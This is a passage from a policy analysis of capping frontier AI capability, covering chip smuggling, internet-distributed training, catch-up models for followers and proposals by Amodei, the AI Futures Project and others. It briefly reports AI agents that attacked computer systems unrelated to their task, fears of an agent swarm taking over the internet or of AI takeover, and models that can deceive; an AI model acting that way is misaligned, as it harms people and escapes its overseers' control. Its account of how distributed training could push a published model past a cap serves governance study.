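Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which come to nearly 300,000. Adjusting that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at anywhere from 10% to 80%.

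Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If those cases are typical, investigating a few very large buyers would be more effective than searching for small dealers. Customs records also suggest large shipments. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

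China also makes its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Some of that output still depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Huawei has been using up stockpiled and smuggled supplies.

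Renting is simpler than either and generally legal under American export rules. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Chinese customers can rent chips in any quantity, including those Nvidia may not sell to them. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese customers rent. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that the American government cannot enforce its existing policies without some form of customer check.

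A cap is easier to enforce when computing power is rented out than when chips are sold. A cloud company can cut off a customer that approaches the ceiling, but nobody can remotely disable a smuggled chip unless its maker has built in a way to do so. Signatories could therefore rent computing power for work below the ceiling to outsiders that accept monitoring. Outsiders with cheap, reliable access would have less reason to smuggle chips.

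The table compares these amounts with what a run of 10^26 operations would need.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Computing power available to OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Needed for 10^26 operations in 100 days | 20,000 |

Even the low estimate of smuggled chips, 290,000, is more than fourteen times the number needed for such a run. Chip controls therefore cannot keep China below a ceiling of 10^26 operations. They can make exceeding it slower and more expensive, because smuggled chips are scattered among many owners and a developer uses far more computing power for experiments than for its final run.

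Chip controls matter more if the ceiling is far above what outsiders can reach today. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the world's total grew at the same rate, an outsider that held 10% of it and could get no more chips would hold 4% after one year and 1.6% after two.

### Training over the internet

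Most proposals for controlling AI through chips assume that training a capable model requires a large data center, which inspectors can find. Distributed training weakens that assumption. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two versions. A large company can link several of its own data centers, or a community can pool computers over the internet with nobody in overall control.

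Training a large model over the internet is slow because the computers must exchange so much data. In ordinary training, many computers hold copies of the same model and each processes different data. After every step they combine their results to update the model's parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, exchanging each update over a typical home connection would take about eight days. Training took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last some 5,000 years.

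DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each computer take many training steps alone before it exchanges results with the others. If they exchange results every 500 steps, the computers send one five-hundredth as much data, with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight wastes about a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing power as a single data center.

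Participants can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model with 72 billion parameters, the largest run of this kind as of March 2026. Each participant took 30 training steps between exchanges. It then divided its changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, keeping the rest to add to the next round. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. Sending all 4,096 numbers at the usual 32 bits each would have taken 146 times as much data, and sending them after every step would have taken about 4,400 times as much. Participants computed for 20 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took about 70 seconds.

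Participants did not need permission to join. A program scored each contribution by how much it reduced the model's errors, rejected those that looked copied or careless, and rewarded the rest through a cryptocurrency network. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 at a time. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece, so people with only home computers could not take part.

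The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Training took about 5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is 1/200 of 10^26 and about 1/1,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4.

The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for the largest runs of any kind. If both trends continued, internet training would take about five and a half years to match the largest runs, but it would pass a fixed ceiling of 10^26 operations less than two years after March 2026.

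Epoch AI doubts that internet groups can gather enough chips to catch up with the leaders this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak speed, a fifth of the ceiling. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. Paying participants therefore probably attracts more computing power than relying on volunteers, but a group that openly planned to break a cap might have trouble paying people in countries that enforced it.

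A state or a large company can distribute training more easily, because it can connect its own sites with fast cables. A ten-gigawatt run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Companies would do this mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity. A government that wanted to hide a run could use the same method to avoid building one conspicuous site.

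### Volunteers and models near the ceiling

Small and volunteer groups are unlikely to be the first to reach a capability ceiling, but they are much better placed to push someone else's model past it, because the later stages of training need less computing power and are easier to divide.

In reinforcement learning, separate computers can run the model's attempts at a task without communicating with one another, and their copies of the model can be a few updates out of date without much harm. The company Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 computers around the world attempted problems, and a smaller group of machines used those attempts to train QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to Epoch AI, the computers making the attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model.

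Suppose a company publishes a model that took 10^26 operations to train and is just below a capability ceiling, and that another 1% of training would take it above. The network that trained Covenant-72B ran at about 9 × 10^17 operations a second. At that speed, it would need three and a half years to train such a model from scratch, but only 13 days to add the extra 1%. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so 13 days is probably too low, but even ten times as long would be less than five months.

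Such a group needs good training tasks as well as computing power, and the leading companies keep their tasks secret. Without good tasks, the group may get little improvement from its computing power.

Chip controls barely affect distributed training by volunteers. A few hundred chips spread among dozens of owners would fall below any practical threshold for licenses or customer checks. Signatories have more influence over the model that volunteers start from. If nobody publishes a model close to the ceiling, volunteers need to do much more training to reach it.

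### How nuclear supply controls survived holdouts

Governments have kept nuclear weapons, another dangerous technology, to a few states for over half a century, although some refused to take part. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five of these as nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

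In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporting countries tightened their controls and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and on what conditions. Since 1992 they have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to a country unless it accepts international inspections of all its nuclear facilities, although they made an exception for India in 2008.

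This worked largely because a bomb needs material that is hard to make. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope that weapons use, and bomb makers usually raise that share to about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the inspections, counts 25 kilograms of that isotope in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a weapon. Producing either takes large, specialized plants.

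Nuclear knowledge spread more easily than weapons-grade material. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya still had no weapons-grade uranium when it gave up its program in 2003. A holdout's bombs did not make bombs easier for others to build, so the nonproliferation regime could survive a few failures.

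Like enriched uranium, AI chips come from only a few suppliers, and outsiders cannot copy them. But weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, while companies buy millions of AI chips a year for ordinary business. The amount of uranium in a bomb also stays roughly constant, while the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. The greatest difference is that a finished model can be copied, so if one holdout trains a model above the ceiling and publishes it, anyone with enough chips can run it. A chip regime could therefore tolerate holdouts that kept their models private, but not even one that published them.

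The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered states an incentive to give up nuclear weapons. They kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and members that had the technology promised to help them. An AI agreement could similarly guarantee chips and cloud access to states that stayed below the ceiling.

### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to enforce common AI standards. States would set up an International AI Organization to check whether each member's laws meet the standards and whether the member enforces them. It would certify states rather than companies or projects. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialized chips. The organization could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

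Models for an agreement include the bodies that set international standards for aviation and shipping. Another is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short, so that banks treat them with caution. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the agreement and that trade rules would bring in others.

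The proposal concerns safety standards in general, but these could include a capability cap. Certifying states would reduce the number of parties to check, because an organization could check whether about 200 governments inspect their startups and volunteer groups, but could never inspect every group itself. Certification would also give each government a reason to police its own territory, and such policing finally ended the illegal production of CFC-11 in China. A volunteer network spread over many countries would be harder to assign to one government, though each certified state could still act against the participants in its territory.

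The import ban looks harder to enforce than the chip ban. A customs officer cannot tell whether a car's designers used an uncertified model, and software does not pass through customs. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up a similar ban on goods made with CFCs. A narrower ban on selling the AI services of uncertified companies would be easier to apply.

Trager and colleagues exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect these to need a different approach. That makes the agreement easier to negotiate but leaves out developers that may have the strongest reasons to exceed a cap. A certified state could also move a project into its defense ministry to escape the rules.

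### Whether controls build up a rival supplier

Huang told the Senate committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. The argument against controls is that customers who cannot buy American chips will pay someone else to develop replacements, and the United States will then have nothing left to withhold. China's government is already pushing for domestic replacements. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers are under pressure to cover up to 80% of domestic demand, and that the research firm TrendForce expected them to take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips (the speed at which they can move data to and from memory) rose by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, compared with 13% for other chips.

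The main reply is that Huawei is held back by shortages of memory and advanced manufacturing, not of customers, and extra sales would not fix those shortages quickly. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced for it that year, the figure would be only 11%. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

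Selling chips to China would also help Chinese developers now, in return for uncertain influence later. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the H200 far better for training than any other chip available there. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that demand for chips exceeds supply, so every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies.

A ban on finished chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on lithography machines and memory limits how many it can supply. The objection therefore applies mainly to bans on finished chips, and it becomes more serious the longer a cap has to last. A cap of two or three years would probably end before Chinese suppliers could replace what signatories withheld, but one meant to last into the 2030s might not.

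If China joined the cap, its chipmakers would come under the same restrictions as everyone else's. Anyone still outside the agreement would then have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips, and the supply chain that China built in response to American export controls would help to enforce the agreement.

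## How long a cap among the leaders lasts as others catch up

A cap that binds just the few most advanced developers protects people fully only until the first outsider reaches the capped level. How long that takes depends on how far behind the outsiders are and how fast they advance once the leaders have stopped.

Suppose that when the leaders reach the ceiling, their followers are where the leaders were L months earlier. If the followers then advance at a fraction s of the leaders' former pace, they reach the ceiling after L/s months. The table sets the lag L at four and seven months because most estimates for open-weight models fall in that range.

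| Lag when the leaders stop | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

The time followers take to catch up is counted from when the leaders reach the ceiling, which may be well before the leaders sign an agreement. If negotiators set the ceiling at the level of today's best models and then talk for six months, followers who are four months behind and keep up their pace will reach it before the agreement is signed. A higher ceiling gives negotiators more time but allows more dangerous systems.

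The outsider closest behind the leaders is not always the first to reach the cap. A company four months behind that slows to half the leaders' earlier pace needs eight months, while a government laboratory seven months behind that matches that pace needs only seven. The leaders' actual lead also matters more than the lead seen in public releases, which leaves out the months they spend testing models before release.

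### Copying and independent research

A follower advances partly through the work of its own researchers and chips, and partly by copying the leaders. After the leaders stop, its own work continues, but it gains less from copying as it runs out of things to copy.

Suppose a follower's own work would carry it forward at a fraction r of the leaders' former pace, even if it learned nothing from them. Suppose also that the speed it gains by copying is proportional to the remaining gap. Before the cap, the two parts add up to the leaders' pace, so the gap stays at L. After the leaders stop, the gap closes and copying slows down. The follower reaches the ceiling after:

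L × ln(1/r) / (1 − r) months

| Pace from the follower's own work (r) | Average s on the way to the ceiling | Time with a 4-month lag | Time with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 5.5 months | 10 months |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 10 months | 18 months |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 16 months | 28 months |

A follower that does no research of its own gets ever closer to the cap without reaching it. But even a little independent research considerably shortens the time it takes to catch up, because the follower can get most of the way using what the leaders have already found. A follower would be held to an average s of 0.25 only if 98% of its original pace depended on copying.

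Signatories could slow copying by keeping their best models off the market, but they would lose sales. They could slow independent research by withholding chips. Neither measure does much against a follower that relies mainly on the method it doesn't target.

### Evidence on the followers' pace

No group of leading developers has ever stopped advancing, so the evidence is indirect. The closest case is the lull after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests to put 179 models on one scale. The best models improved by an average of 0.55 points a year. GPT-4o, which came out 14 months after GPT-4, scored 0.17 points higher, so the leaders were improving at about a quarter of their average pace.

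The followers kept advancing, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B caught up with the best closed models in the summer of 2024. Meta had enough computing power to do this on its own. Epoch AI estimates that it used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. This suggests that s is high for a follower with plenty of chips, although the leaders had only slowed down and rivals could still learn from them.

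More recent figures fit copying better. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best closed models gained 12 points between April 2025 and April 2026. The best open models gained 9 points over nearly the same period, at almost 90% of the leaders' pace. The leaders then sped up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 15 points above the best score in April.

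If open models had continued at their earlier pace, they would have been about seven months behind by December. Raschka found a lag of three months, though on a different index, so the developers of open models had probably sped up too. Followers that copy the leaders would speed up automatically, since faster leaders give them more to copy. But followers could also have sped up by using AI in their own research.

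AI assistance makes s harder to predict. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's models are probably improving at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research. A follower without that help would have an s of about 0.5. But as it approached the ceiling, its own models would become as useful for research as the leaders' had been. It would then speed up, which would work against the slowdown from having less to copy.

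Cotra's conclusion rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy may make a cap last longer, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the signatories are complying.

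These figures assume that every leader has signed. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025, which came from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another. That is less than five months of progress at the average pace. A company in that group has its own chips and researchers, so its s would be close to 1, and a cap that left it out might last only a few months.

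### The falling price of the ceiling

Outsiders also benefit as training becomes cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family used the same methods and differed mainly in size, so comparing their scores shows how much capability increases with computing power. Any further improvement in newer models must come from better methods or data.

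The estimate is very uncertain because it differs for each Llama family. The central figures are fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Among the models that used computing power most efficiently, the central estimate was ninefold. The table applies these rates to an illustrative training run that costs $1 billion today, assuming the methods spread to everyone and chip prices stay the same.

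| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 4-fold | $250 million | $63 million |
| 6-fold | $167 million | $28 million |
| 9-fold | $111 million | $12 million |
| 20-fold | $50 million | $2.5 million |

Only a few companies and governments could afford to reach the ceiling at $1 billion, but hundreds of companies could at $28 million. A cap may also speed up this fall in cost. Companies that cannot sell a more capable model will compete on price, so they have more reason to look for cheaper ways to train and run models at the ceiling. Outsiders can use any of those methods that leak, and they will also find a finished model cheaper to run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

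Some followers have done better than a sixfold yearly gain would predict. The table compares models with similar scores on Epoch AI's index.

| Earlier model | Later open-weight model | Time between them | Reduction in training compute | Reduction at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2 | 14 months | 21-fold | 8-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 3 months | 8-fold | 1.6-fold |
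| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 6 months | 11-fold | 2.3-fold |

Distillation may account for part of the difference, and Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate. The leaders may also have used less computing power than estimated, since the figures for all three earlier models come from outsiders. These pairs are also striking examples rather than a random sample.

Outsiders also get more chips each year. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. An outsider that now has a hundredth of the computing power it needs to reach the ceiling would take almost four years to get there if its capacity grew as fast as the world's but its methods didn't improve. It would take about two and a half years if its methods improved sixfold a year but it got no more chips, and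 a year and a half with both. A complete chip embargo would therefore delay this outsider by about a year.

Under a ceiling on training compute, by contrast, the signatories can keep improving. Ho and colleagues calculate that better methods would raise scores by about 0.3 points a year at constant compute, a little over half the usual pace. The signatories could then stay ahead of outsiders that had reached the same compute limit.

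### How many developers could reach it

Two forecasts give an idea of how quickly more models would reach a compute ceiling. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected total spending on AI computing and divided it among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year.

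| Models above the threshold | Kumar and Manning's median | Their 90% range | Epoch AI's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, end of 2026 | 77 | 51 to 119 | – |
| 10^26 operations, end of 2026 | 24 | 12 to 38 | about 30 |
| 10^25 operations, end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 | – |
| 10^26 operations, end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 | – |

Epoch AI's alternative scenarios range from 10 to 80 AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and its median projection exceeds 200 by the start of 2030.

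No complete public count for December 2026 exists to compare with these forecasts. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 operations and could not rule out 22 more. This is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45 for the end of that year. Only two models on the list were above 10^26, and Epoch AI called its estimate for one of them, Claude Opus 4, speculative.

The forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 operations may be too high. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that level, including some that advanced the frontier. Forecasters would have expected Anthropic to be among the largest contributors to the count. If other leading developers also got more from later training stages and less from larger runs, the true number could be well below 24. A lower count would not reassure the signatories of a cap, because it would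 mean that outsiders can match the best models without a run of 10^26 operations.

A cap has to cover developers, each of which may have several models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers: seven American companies, three Chinese ones, Mistral in France and Aramco, the Saudi oil company. At the end of 2023, only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had such models, four in total. If those three companies had agreed then to stop at 10^25 operations, nine others would have passed them within about a year and a half.

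These counts leave out many models that a capability cap would have to cover. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Anyone who improves a published model in the same way adds nothing to the total, even if the result exceeds the cap.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They projected that about 15 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest, steady through 2028. The number holds steady only because the largest run keeps growing, which raises the threshold past older models. If the leaders stopped at a ceiling, more models would accumulate near it each year.

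### What signatories do when outsiders arrive

When an outsider reaches the ceiling, the signatories can keep the cap, raise it, admit the outsider or abandon the agreement.

If each system above the ceiling adds to the danger, the signatories' restraint is still useful after an outsider passes them. Suppose each developer above the ceiling has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The risk of at least one disaster is 10% with one outsider above the ceiling, and rises to 41% if four signatories follow.

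However, signatories now lose more by keeping the cap, because customers can buy a better model elsewhere. In the ten-developer example, four signatories gain 1 each when the loss from keeping the cap is 7. If the outsider's arrival raises that loss to 9, each is 1 worse off than without a cap, and all four would rather abandon it. Admitting a fifth developer would save the agreement, since all five members would then gain 1 each. The fifth developer has a reason to join, because the cap would collapse without it and it would get 0.

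The four could instead raise the ceiling to win back some customers. But if the higher ceiling halves both what they lose and the safety they provide, each is still 0.5 worse off than without a cap. Raising the ceiling helps only if the share of lost business it recovers is larger than the share of safety it gives up.

If one system above the ceiling is enough to cause a disaster, the signatories have to bring a follower into the agreement before it crosses the ceiling. The follower also has the least to lose by joining early. If it signs when it is eight months from the ceiling, it gives up nothing for those eight months, but if it signs once it reaches the ceiling, it immediately gives up its first chance to overtake the leaders. Signatories should therefore make their best offer early.

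Once an outsider has exceeded the cap, the payoffs in this case favor abandoning it, because each signatory still bears the loss and gets no safety in return. But a signatory can rarely be sure that one breach is enough to cause disaster. If it is, and the disaster is total, the extra sales from abandoning the cap will be worthless. The decision therefore matters only if the first breach is not fatal, and then restraint by the others still reduces the risk. This is a reason to keep the cap when in doubt, unless the signatories have good evidence that a stronger system of their own could prevent the disaster.

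Signatories may also raise the ceiling repeatedly to stay ahead. If outsiders move at half the leaders' former pace, they need six months to cover a ceiling increase worth three months of the leaders' former progress. Leaders that keep raising the ceiling this way advance at half their former pace, so the cap now limits them to the outsiders' pace. If outsiders can match the leaders' former pace, the leaders can't slow down at all and still stay ahead. This conflicts with Pachocki's proposal, because an outsider could force developers to choose between waiting for a monitoring milestone and keeping their lead.

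If an outsider passes the signatories, those that abandon the cap may quickly regain the lead, because they can apply research that accumulated while they waited. An outsider can't count on staying ahead for long, which makes exceeding the cap less rewarding. But several companies would then make large jumps in capability at the same time, with little opportunity to test the results.

### Whether a short lead is enough

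The value of a temporary cap depends on what the signatories can do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Today's models can do both, and Amodei considers them a very rich source of evidence about what goes wrong. By this reasoning, a month at the cap is worth more than a month's pause several years earlier.

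In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the opposing view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". It doesn't expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the safety research. It concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

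The two positions are partly about different goals. An extra year could greatly reduce the risk and still leave it far above what Lifland would accept. Research on models at the ceiling might make systems of about that strength much safer without proving that the same methods work on far stronger ones. The value of a short lead therefore depends partly on how far above the ceiling the signatories plan to go afterwards.

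The catch-up model shows what each view requires of the followers if the leaders stop completely and China stays outside.

| Time the leaders want | Highest s that allows it with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 2 years | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 5 years | 0.07 | 0.12 |

A cap among the leaders would last five years only if outsiders made almost no progress, which supports Lifland's case for including China. Even two years looks unlikely, since the followers kept advancing during the lull after GPT-4. One year is plausible if the true lag is seven months and signatories restrict both chips and distillation.

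Amodei wants to slow development, not halt it, and believes that coordinated pacing can preserve the American lead. In the model, this is possible if followers depend heavily on copying. Suppose dangerous systems are a year away at full speed, and the leaders gain an extra year by slowing to half speed. Followers whose own work gives them a quarter of the leaders' former pace would also slow down, because they would have less to copy. The leaders' lead would shrink from seven months' worth of progress to a little over two and then stay there. But followers that could keep up full speed on their own would overtake the leaders after 14 months, or after eight if they started only four months behind.

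Current measures delay dangerous capabilities by much less than a year. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model will postpone them by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The two sides also disagree about when to use the lead. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's reasoning suggests that safety work would be more useful later, on more capable models, and a pause now would leave less of the lead for it.

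How much the leaders would lose from a failed negotiation also depends on the followers. If the followers mostly copy, the leaders can rebuild much of their advantage by returning to full speed, because they will again produce new methods faster than others can adopt them. If the followers do their own research at the same pace as the leaders, the leaders will not regain the lead they lost during the months of negotiation.

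## Whom current proposals would bind and how they treat outsiders

If the leading developers capped their AI's capability, outsiders could reach the cap within months, so a plan for slowing AI would work only briefly unless it dealt with them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would start with one company and then bring in others. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, has one plan for AI companies and a larger one for the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for now, has drafted a treaty that the same two countries would lead. MIRI's draft sets a ceiling on training compute, while Amodei's plan and the AI Futures Project's plan for companies mainly limit the speed of development.

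| Proposal | Who starts | How it widens | What happens to outsiders | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic | Laws in democratic countries, then talks with China | China stays under chip export controls | Safety tests before release |
| Limit on research computing | Leading AI companies | Governments use the delay to negotiate | They have weaker models to copy | The limit covers computing, not release |
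| Plan A | The United States and China | Dozens of companies catch up | They benefit from public research | All AI research becomes public |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China | Other states join, under pressure if necessary | They get no AI chips and risk sanctions or attack | Existing models stay in use, with a limit on further training |

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

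In the first step, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Bank regulators sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons. (Rivals that jointly hold back their products may violate antitrust law.) Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps can overlap, and no particular event triggers the move from one to the next.

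*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the democratic stage in November. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The government could block a model's release, or even a company's internal training or use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. That power comes closest to a cap, but officials would apply it case by case. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature, but still prefers the government's judgment to the companies'.

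Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that applying such a rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

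If outsiders do not wait, the rule also reduces the leaders' advantage. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and waits 90 days before using its new model for research. It can then use the model for about one month before an outsider has an equally good one. With a 14-day wait, it would have three and a half months.

A company could escape such a law only by moving its work abroad, so free riding within one country is manageable. Getting China to accept a cap is harder. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". By contrast, members of the Montreal Protocol lifted their trade restrictions for any country that joined or complied. If chip controls would remain even after China accepted a cap, they would slow China down without giving it a reason to sign.

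### Limits on research computing

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose what they use their chips for and an independent auditor to verify the figures. A company would log every job, separate the work that improves AI capabilities from everything else, and publish the totals. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to improving capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, including safety. It would then cut the capabilities share to an agreed maximum.

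They estimate that a maximum of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable agreement in place.

This kind of restraint costs a company less than leaving chips idle, because it can use them to serve more customers. But the company keeps the chips, so one that had cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of its computing power could more than quadruple that research as soon as it left the agreement. Because the limit is a share of the company's computing power, it also loosens as the company buys chips. If that computing power grew as fast as the world's, 3.3-fold a year, 15% of it would equal the original 64% after about 15 months.

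*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. The limits would not slow Chinese companies' own research.

Under Plan B, the AI Futures Project's fallback if negotiations fail, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China by other means. Because China's pace would determine its own, the United States could not promise to stay below any capability ceiling.

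### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In this scenario, companies make all their AI research public, and dozens of other companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

Plan A encourages followers' progress, which most plans for a cap treat as a threat. This is meant to reduce the risk that a few people gain control of the only superintelligent systems. Plan A also predicts that governments will enforce limits better if everyone can see what the companies are doing. It therefore gives up control over knowledge and relies on control over chips.

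Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who worked on the plan, describes how auditors in chip factories would make sure that new chips went to monitored data centers, where other auditors would check the monitoring equipment. The United States and China could then each be confident that they were able to monitor at least 98.5% of the other's chips.

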